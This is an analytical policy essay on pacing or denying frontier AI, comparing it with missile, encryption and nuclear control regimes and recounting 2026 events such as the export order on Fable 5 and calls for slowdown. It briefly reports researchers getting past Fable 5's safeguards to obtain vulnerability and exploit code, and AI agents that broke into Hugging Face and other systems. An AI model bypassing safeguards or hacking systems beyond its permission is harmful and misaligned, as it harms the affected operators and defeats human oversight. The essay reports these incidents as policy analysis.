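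The lag depends on how fast each side improves. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so suppose a leader with the money and the chips triples its compute annually. With algorithms that also improve sixfold a year, its effective compute grows 18-fold a year. A follower that stays at a tenth of the leader's level is ln 10 / ln 18, or about 0.8 years, behind. If denial instead freezes the follower's supply of chips, the lag grows by four to five months every year.

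| Compute | Algorithms | Lag now | Lag in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for both | Both improve sixfold a year | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Both triple it each year | Both improve sixfold a year | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Only the leader triples it | Both improve sixfold a year | 0.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Constant for both | Leader improves sixfold, follower threefold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |

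A constant lag of 0.8 years would be close to the longer estimates of the gap between China and the United States, but the match proves little because the tenfold difference in compute is an assumption. The table is more useful for comparing policies. In it, keeping algorithms secret can lengthen the lag about as much as freezing the supply of chips.

A shortage of chips may harm research more than a model's final training run. Suppose that run takes 10^26 operations, 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed. At the rate assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s could finish it in about 23 days, and the same number of Chinese chips, each a third as fast, in about 70. Real clusters would take longer because they run below their ideal speed. A cluster the size of Meituan's would be large enough for such a run. If frontier runs are about this size, a shortage of chips for them is probably not the main reason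 that Chinese models are behind.

Developers also need chips for research, because they find better algorithms by running many experiments. They need more chips to serve the customers whose payments fund that research. Denying chips to a rival may therefore slow it mostly by reducing how many ideas it can test. That effect would take longer to notice than a cancelled training run.

### Secret methods and skilled people

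A company can keep a training method secret, but not for long if competitors are working on the same problem. Fable 5.1 reached a new high score in September, and Moonshot matched that score about two months later. Moonshot may have found the same methods, used different ones or learned from American outputs, and its result does not show which. A government that relies on secrecy also depends on private companies to maintain it. A company may publish its research to attract staff, and a Chinese company can publish whatever it likes.

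Skilled people take know-how with them. German and Austrian scientists brought centrifuge principles out of the Soviet Union, and Khan brought designs back from the Netherlands. In 1955 the United States made the mistake of deporting Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communist sympathies, who went on to lead China's missile programme.

Governments can restrict access to skilled staff to some extent. The American chip controls of October 2022 required Americans to get a licence before helping certain advanced Chinese chip factories, and some American engineers left their jobs there. Such a rule works best where a skill takes years of practice on particular machines. AI research relies less on specialised equipment, and China trains many engineers of its own, so losing access to American staff would probably delay Chinese AI companies less than it delayed Chinese chipmakers.

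### The encryption controls of the 1990s

American export controls on encryption are the best-known attempt to withhold software. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, it generally let companies export mass-market products only if their keys, the secret numbers that unlock a message, were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 a French student broke a message with 40-bit protection in about eight days by trying keys on computers at research institutions. A 128-bit key, which customers in the United States could use, has 2^88 times as many values.

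The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Supporters also exported PGP's source code in printed books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing customers because of the controls. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

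Throughout this period Americans could legally develop and use strong encryption at home. The controls were meant to keep it from foreigners. They failed because the mathematics was public, one programmer could turn it into a working product, and any personal computer could run that product.

Published algorithms and open weights resemble PGP, since anyone can copy them for almost nothing and no government can get the copies back. But one programmer cannot rebuild a closed frontier model from a textbook, and a company can sell access to it while keeping the weights on its own servers. Denial can therefore work as long as the company protects the weights and no competitor publishes a model as good. Recent lags between closed and published models suggest that denial of general abilities lasts a matter of months.

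### How far the comparisons with centrifuges and chips hold

As with centrifuges, AI know-how has spread through published work, and small teams have often caught up quickly. But old AI capabilities become easier to reproduce much faster than centrifuges did. By the estimates used above, 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, one two-hundredth of the 10^26 assumed for a frontier run. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would close that gap in ln 200 / ln 6, or about three years, provided that a small cluster could benefit from all the improvements. Centrifuges took two decades to go from a failed wartime project to something a few dozen people could build.

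Protecting AI weights is more like guarding a finished weapon than a blueprint, because a state with a stolen model can use it as soon as it has enough chips. A state with a stolen centrifuge design still has to build and run hundreds or thousands of machines before it has material for a bomb.

Chips are a better comparison for how denial affects a rival's progress, because frontier developers keep needing more of them and only a few companies can make the best ones. Yet China's long delay in chipmaking has led to a much shorter delay in AI. A chipmaker without EUV machines has few good alternatives, whereas an AI developer short of chips can rent some, distil other models and improve its algorithms. The rule of November 2026 and the blocks on distillation test how much those alternatives contributed. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027 even as Chinese chip production grows,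 the alternatives probably mattered a great deal.

Chips could become more decisive if AI systems do most AI research. The rate at which a developer finds new algorithms would then depend on how many chips it has and how good its existing models are, so a country short of chips would also have fewer new algorithms to make up for the shortage. Suppliers would find it harder to restrain the leading companies by withholding inputs, because those companies would produce more of their own research capacity and would need other suppliers mainly for chips.

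## Whether suppliers restrain their own programmes

The MTCR's members include most of the world's leading missile builders, and joining does not limit what a state may build. The main exceptions came from American pressure. A few states gave up missiles to win American support for their membership, and South Korea accepted limits on its missiles for 42 years. In June 2026 the United States put similar pressure on an AI company, but the resulting restrictions covered who could use two models, and the company remained free to train better ones.

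### Members' own missiles

The United States, Britain and France helped found the MTCR in 1987, and all three still have nuclear missiles that can fly thousands of kilometres. Russia joined in 1995 with an arsenal of intercontinental missiles, and in 2022 it tested a new one, the Sarmat. India joined in 2016. Its Agni-V missile has a range of more than 5,000 kilometres, and in March 2024 India tested it with several warheads for the first time.

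Members without nuclear weapons have the same freedom. Turkey, a member since 1997, flew its Tayfun ballistic missile more than 500 kilometres in 2022. South Korea makes ballistic missiles with a range of at least 800 kilometres. Other members would normally refuse to sell either country missiles in the regime's strictest category.

The regime also left earlier agreements between members in place, so the United States could keep supplying Britain with submarine-launched missiles, according to CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. The paper argues that American refusals to sell missiles and drones encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries. Turkey and South Korea are members, so controls meant for other countries may have added to members' own programmes. But all three countries have dangerous neighbours and would probably have built many of these weapons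 anyway.

### Giving up missiles to join

Existing members admit new ones by consensus, so any member can set its own conditions for an applicant. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), from September 1993 the United States would support applicants that enforced export controls and gave up "offensive" ballistic missiles, which in practice meant those above the regime's main threshold. Applicants could keep civilian space rockets and, as members, apply to buy parts for them from other members. Until then, the United States had presumed that it would deny such sales, even to members.

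Some members of Congress objected because a rocket that launches satellites uses almost the same technology as a ballistic missile. Critics warned that the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket" that states would join to build bigger rockets.

Brazil had the most to gain from joining the MTCR, whose embargo had almost halted work on its VLS satellite launcher. It gave up its missile projects, passed an export control law and joined in 1995, but kept the VLS. It gained little, because the VLS never put a satellite into orbit. An explosion on the launch pad killed 21 people in 2003, and Brazil eventually cancelled the rocket.

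South Africa gave up more, ending both its ballistic missile programme and its closely related space launcher in 1993 or 1994, before joining in 1995. It wanted better access to sensitive technology, but it had also concluded that the launcher would lose money. American officials had argued this for years, using a RAND study on the poor economics of new launchers. South Africa had also recently dismantled its nuclear weapons, so it no longer needed missiles to carry them. The American condition may therefore have affected when South Africa ended the programmes more than whether it did.

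| Member | Joined | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | 1987 | Nothing | Nuclear missiles |
| Argentina | 1993 | Condor II missile and the related space launcher | No large rocket |
| South Africa | 1995 | Ballistic missile and space launcher | No large rocket |
| Brazil | 1995 | Missile projects | Space launcher |
| Russia | 1995 | Part of a rocket technology sale to India | Nuclear missiles |
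| Ukraine | 1998 | A sale to an Iranian nuclear power plant | Scud missiles |
| India | 2016 | Nothing | Nuclear missiles |

The make-or-buy model helps to explain which countries accepted the condition. Suppose a country's space programme costs 8 without foreign technology and 4 with it, so joining saves 4. The government will give up a missile programme worth 3 to it. But if its engineers learn to manage without imports and the cost without foreign technology falls to 5, joining saves only 1, and the government will keep its missiles. The condition works best on a country that still needs foreign technology and places little value on missiles.

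The condition soon failed in Ukraine's case. Ukraine had inherited Scuds and a large rocket industry from the Soviet Union, and it wanted to join on the same terms as Russia. In 1997 it refused to give up the Scuds or its right to build new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 kilometres. The United States gave way the next year, after Ukraine agreed not to supply turbines for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant.

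The founders did not have to meet the condition because they wrote the rules before it existed. Russia got an exception because it had too many nuclear missiles for anyone to expect it to give them up for a place in the MTCR, and because Washington mainly wanted to stop its exports. Russia agreed to sell India rocket engines without the technology for making them, and in return gained entry to the commercial satellite launch market. Bowen cites reports that Russia still transferred 60 to 80 per cent of the technology.

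### Why India kept its missiles

In 1993 an American official hoped that the offer of space technology might attract even India to the regime. India joined in 2016 and kept all its missiles. Spector notes that this was consistent with the treatment of earlier nuclear-armed members.

By then India needed the regime's technology less. It had begun building rockets with Western help long before 1987, and it went on to develop much of what the MTCR's members later refused to sell. In 2014 it successfully flew a satellite launcher with an Indian-made engine of the kind Russia had agreed not to teach it to build. Bowen thinks the embargo had slowed India's missile programme considerably, but India still didn't depend on the regime's technology enough to give up its missiles for access to it. India also wanted nuclear missiles to deter China and Pakistan, both of which had their own.

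Members also had more reason to admit India. Chaurasiya and Yadav (2024), in *India's Membership to the Missile Technology Control Regime*, give most weight to the nuclear deal with the United States, which they think changed how other governments saw India. They also mention India's record of not spreading nuclear technology, its growing market, and its missile and space industries. India had followed the MTCR's export guidelines voluntarily since 2008. The main obstacle they describe was Italy, which held up India's admission because of an unrelated dispute over two Italian marines whom India had charged with murder.

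Chaurasiya and Yadav write in an Indian defence journal and call India's record "impeccable", so they may overstate how much that record mattered. Pakistan's missiles were also partly home-made, yet Washington did not make the same effort for it. India's value as a partner against China probably mattered at least as much as its record.

### South Korea's missile guidelines

In a 1979 memorandum, eight years before the MTCR existed, South Korea agreed not to develop missiles with a range of more than 180 kilometres. It had tested a ballistic missile in 1978, which worried the United States because South Korea had recently sought nuclear weapons too. In return for the agreement, South Korea got American parts and technology for missiles within the limit. It also depended on American troops for its defence, which made Washington's request for a limit hard to refuse.

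By 1997 South Korea wanted to leave the memorandum and join the MTCR. North Korea was building longer-range missiles, and Seoul complained that the memorandum was also holding back its space rockets. The two governments broadly agreed on a new limit of 300 kilometres, but Washington, concerned about how China, North Korea and Japan might react, also wanted full transparency about South Korea's missile work. The two sides settled in January 2001, and South Korea joined the MTCR two months later.

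| Year | What the guidelines allowed |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Ballistic missiles with a range of 180 km and a 500 kg payload |
| 2001 | 300 km with 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km with 500 kg, or heavier payloads over shorter distances |
| 2017 | 800 km with any payload |
| 2020 | No change for missiles, but solid-fuelled space rockets became permissible |
| 2021 | The two presidents ended the guidelines in May |

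The guidelines seem to have kept South Korea from building larger missiles that it wanted, because it built them soon after each limit was relaxed. Five years after the range limit rose to 800 kilometres in 2012, it tested a missile with that range. After the payload limit ended in 2017, it developed one with a warhead of about two tonnes. South Korea also invested in cruise missiles with light payloads, whose range the guidelines had not limited since 2001, and built some that could fly about 1,500 kilometres.

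MTCR membership had little to do with how South Korea's missile programme developed. The bilateral guidelines set the limits that mattered, and the United States relaxed them as North Korea's arsenal grew and as American officials came to want stronger allies in Asia. South Korea had also become a rich country with its own arms industry, so American parts were less valuable to it than in 1979.

### The American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

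Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations, for cyber defence. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

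The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, the order denied foreign hackers very little that they could not get from other models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

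The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The department regularly sends such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

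- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Export regulations allow the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both grounds had weaknesses. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over a network was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call Fable 5's answer to a question a release of the technology, because the user never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a user can extract some of the model's abilities through distillation.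 But a skilled engineer can also partly work out a finished program's source code, and the regulations still do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department to explain its evidence and whether it had followed the procedure for controlling emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the episode did not settle how far its authority extends.

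Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

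The order did not limit training. Anthropic could have used the same 19 days to train a larger model, and Fable 5.1 reached a new high score in September. The order affected development only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable 5 until 30 June. That restriction may also have had the strongest legal basis of any part of the order, at least for staff who worked directly with the weights. A lasting version could slow an American AI company that relies on foreign researchers. But the company could apply for licences or hire Americans, and the rule would not limit what they built.

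The order did give the government something to bargain with. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick reports of serious misuse, and computing power for research. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the government's voluntary review of new models.

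A government could use the same threat to get a company to slow its training, in addition to any slowdown companies have pledged voluntarily. The threat would work only on a company that wants foreign customers, and domestic law would be a more direct way to limit training. The June concessions covered safeguards and testing because the government had asked for those.

### The push for sovereign AI

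The order showed foreign governments that they could lose access to a leading American model overnight. Many politicians responded by calling for sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power under their own country's control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from Britain, France, Germany and Finland. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Others looked to France's Mistral, Europe's strongest AI developer, though its models lag behind American ones.

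Some leaders first tried to get access back. At the G7 summit that week, President Macron urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also led talks on sharing advanced models through "trusted partners". At the summit, the Canadian company Cohere sought partnerships that would let governments and companies in every G7 country own models, data and local computing power (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

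Most of this was still talk in the first week, and the largest European plan came before the order. On 3 June the European Commission proposed measures that include tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It estimated the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay. Only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

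Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries the use of GPS in a crisis. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe went ahead despite decades of alliance with the United States, which suggests that a supplier's assurances may not stop even friendly states from building their own.

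Frontier AI is harder to duplicate than a set of satellites, because the leading models change every few months and the cost of matching them keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski think only the United States and China are on a credible path to developing frontier AI independently. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The EU plans four or five large computing sites with about 100,000 processors each, but it will import the processors. One American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

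A country can much more easily run an existing model on its own computers. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical services. Running the model itself would protect a country from another sudden order, provided it had already downloaded the weights, and would not add a competitor at the frontier. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, similarly told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of joining an all-out race.

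The order could eventually make pacing harder, depending on which of these options governments choose. If they fund their own frontier developers, more parties will have to agree to any later slowdown.

### Benefits and patrons

The states that accepted limits at home wanted something that a more powerful government could withhold. South Korea wanted American parts and protection. Brazil wanted help with its space launcher, and the United States could block both that help and Brazil's admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime. The United Arab Emirates has made a similar bargain over AI. In return for American chips for the huge data centre campus it is building, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

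An ally's dependence restrains its missile programme only if the patron also wants the limit. In the early 1990s Israel depended heavily on American military cooperation, and Washington threatened sanctions to make it follow the MTCR's export guidelines. Israel complied but kept its own missiles, because the United States had insisted only on export restraint. South Korea's missile guidelines ended in 2021 when the United States no longer wanted them, although North Korea was more dangerous than ever and South Korea was still an ally dependent on American troops.

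The United States has no such patron in AI. It can put pressure on the Emirates, its own companies and, to some extent, China, but no other government has comparable power over it. A limit that depended on American pressure would therefore not restrain the United States, which has the most capable models, unless it chose to bind itself.

The MTCR's members once considered limits that would have applied to everyone. Canada proposed a worldwide treaty banning ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 kilometres, but in 1995 the members reportedly agreed to reject the idea. The treaty would have required relatively little change from the United States and Russia, because an earlier treaty already barred them from having land-based missiles in most of that range. But most of China's missiles were within the proposed range. Bowen thought China was unlikely to support a ban, in which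 case India would have opposed it and Pakistan would have followed India.

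## Whether limits on domestic programmes have held without a treaty

Iran and North Korea, unlike South Korea, were American adversaries when they agreed to limit their domestic nuclear work. Neither agreement was a treaty. For several years, both countries stopped most of the work their agreements covered, under inspection, but both agreements then collapsed under a new American president. The promises that companies and governments made in 2026 about frontier AI are much weaker, with little inspection and almost no reward for keeping them.

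### What Iran agreed to limit

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It was a political commitment. The State Department told a member of Congress that November that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement and "is not a signed document". The Security Council endorsed it in *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), which welcomed Iran's statement that it would "under no circumstances" seek nuclear weapons.

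Iran already had that obligation under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the numerical limits were new. The treaty doesn't limit how much uranium a non-nuclear state can enrich for peaceful purposes under safeguards, so the informal deal restricted Iran's enrichment more than the treaty did. The limits are in *Annex I*, the nuclear section of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Most of them ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect.

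| What the deal covered | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None | 15 years |
| Centrifuge research | Small numbers of specified models | About 8 to 10 years |

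The caps on machines and on the stockpile reinforced each other. Making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and an IR-1 centrifuge performs about 0.9 of these a year. The 5,060 permitted machines would therefore have needed about 1.1 years. Starting from low-enriched uranium would have cut the work by about two-thirds and the time to about four months. But the permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained only about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA assumes that a bomb needs 25, so Iran would first have had to exceed the stockpile cap to save that much time. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

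The research limits addressed the risk that better centrifuges would let Iran enrich more uranium with fewer machines. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced models with uranium, singly or in small groups, and could not accumulate the enriched uranium. In some tests, welded pipes recombined the enriched and depleted uranium. Iran could expand the tests after eight and a half years.

The deal also banned work useful for designing a bomb, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. This ban was much harder to verify than the limits on centrifuges. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said the agency had limited tools for verifying it, and Russia argued that the agency had no authority to police it. A limit on AI research would face the same difficulty.

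### Inspection and sanctions relief

IAEA inspectors had regular access to Natanz and used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They were also to monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the manufacture of key centrifuge parts for 20. A secret enrichment plant would need both uranium and centrifuges, so Iran would have had to hide the supply of both as well as the plant itself.

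If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to an undeclared site within 14 days, the deal gave a commission of its parties seven more days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran three days to do it. A decision needed only five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran therefore had no veto over inspections, whereas the United States and China would each have one under the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues.

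In return, the other parties lifted UN and EU sanctions over the nuclear programme, along with American sanctions that had penalised foreign companies for trading with Iran. The US Treasury estimated that Iran gained access to a little over $50 billion of its frozen money. Its oil exports roughly doubled. But many foreign banks stayed away because other American sanctions remained and they did not trust the relief to last. Iran Air agreed to buy about 100 aircraft from Airbus but received only three.

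The deal also let Iran buy items on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) lists through an approved and supervised channel, where it had previously been denied them. Any purchase outside the channel was a breach. Like the NSG's own conditions of sale, this gave suppliers influence only while Iran wanted to buy.

### Compliance and collapse

Iran carried out its largest concessions before it received any sanctions relief under the deal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA certified by January 2016 that Iran had eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, stopped enriching at Fordow and destroyed the core of its Arak reactor. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, says 6,104 centrifuges were left in place, including those that Iran could not use for enrichment.

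For more than two years the IAEA's reports showed Iran within the limits on enrichment. Iran twice exceeded a separate 130-tonne limit on heavy water, by less than a tonne each time, and sent the excess abroad. The Trump administration itself certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017. This record is strong evidence of compliance at declared sites but weaker evidence about hidden ones. From 2019 inspectors found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites, though most of the suspected work there dated from the early 2000s.

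President Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not address Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. The United States did not use the deal's procedure for complaints about non-performance, which took about 35 days. It restored its sanctions in two stages over the 180 days after the withdrawal, and by 2019 Iran's oil exports had lost most of their gains.

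Iran stayed within the caps for nearly 14 months after the United States withdrew, while European governments tried to keep some trade going. In July 2019 it exceeded the limit on its stockpile and then the one on enrichment level. By January 2020 it had stopped observing any limit on enrichment, and in February 2021 it ended the extra inspections. Its uranium was soon far closer to weapons grade than it had been before the deal.

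Iran complied while it received sanctions relief and stopped after the relief ended, which suggests that its restraint depended on the relief. It may always have intended to expand its programme once the limits expired, but the deal collapsed first, so this cannot be tested. Even if everyone had complied, the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have ended in January 2026, and the caps on enrichment level and stockpile in January 2031.

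The deal also had a penalty for violations. Any party could complain to the Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them off. No permanent member could veto their return. The United States tried to trigger this "snapback" in 2020, but most council members replied that it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany succeeded in September 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

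### North Korea's frozen reactors

The October 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea was also not a treaty. North Korea agreed to freeze a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and to stop building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors lived at the site to monitor the freeze. In exchange, an American-led consortium would build two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was running.

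North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon during the eight-year freeze. The two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but it never completed them, even after the agreement collapsed. Eight years of neglect therefore had a more lasting effect than the caps on Iran, which had stored most of its surplus centrifuges and could reinstall them.

The framework set precise limits only at Yongbyon. It dealt with enrichment only by referring to an earlier declaration between the two Koreas, and inspectors had no right to search for enrichment work. In the late 1990s North Korea began acquiring centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's laboratory. The United States also fell behind on its commitments. Congress was reluctant to pay for the fuel oil, deliveries were often late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

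That October the Bush administration confronted North Korea about enrichment, and the consortium stopped oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It then reprocessed about 8,000 fuel rods that had been in storage throughout the freeze, and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment on ballistic missiles that opened for signature in 2002, calls on governments to "exercise maximum possible restraint in the development, testing and deployment" of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. It sets no numerical limits, so a state can test a new missile and still claim to have shown restraint.

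### Calls to slow frontier AI in 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown. They noted that every company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone.

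Two companies did pause some model training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Both companies were responding to security problems, and neither committed to a slower pace afterwards.

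On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company and check whether it was keeping its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
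- Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Altman also called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

Neither government was interested. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Trump's reply that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that "Whoever wins AI, wins!" On the same day, 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that Amodei's letter was an attempt to keep a shrinking lead.

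Amodei's terms made that suspicion easy to hold, because he wanted China to accept a speed limit while the United States went on refusing to sell it advanced chips. Iran had accepted its caps in return for sanctions relief, whereas China would have slowed down and remained under the same export controls. Americans who fear Chinese AI have an obvious reason not to sell the chips, but withholding them leaves the United States little to bargain with except the trade threat that Salib and Goldstein recommend.

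Companies also faced a legal obstacle at home. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives companies a reason not to coordinate any slowdown. Supplier regimes do not have this problem because their members are governments.

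### The September summit and the White House accord

American and Chinese officials had begun to discuss AI before the summit. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At talks in Manhattan on 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls.

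During Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was supposed to, but it does not limit which AI models either country trains.

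In November Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, with the talks still to come, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. No outcome from the November round seems to have become public by early December.

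Four days after Xi left, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord at the White House. They committed the companies to four layers of controls and audits for frontier models and called the promise "morally binding", but left open a later law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) points out that the accord creates no legally binding rules, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

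The accord covers how companies control their models, and its supporters did not present it as a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Independent audits could still help pace development later, because any agreed limit would need people inside the companies who could check compliance.

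### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and other projects. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

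*Reacting to Dario's We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their model, Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Suppose the next model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current model does. Getting it 42 days late would then set Anthropic's research back by about 42 × 0.06, or 2.5 days, and would not slow competitors' research at all.

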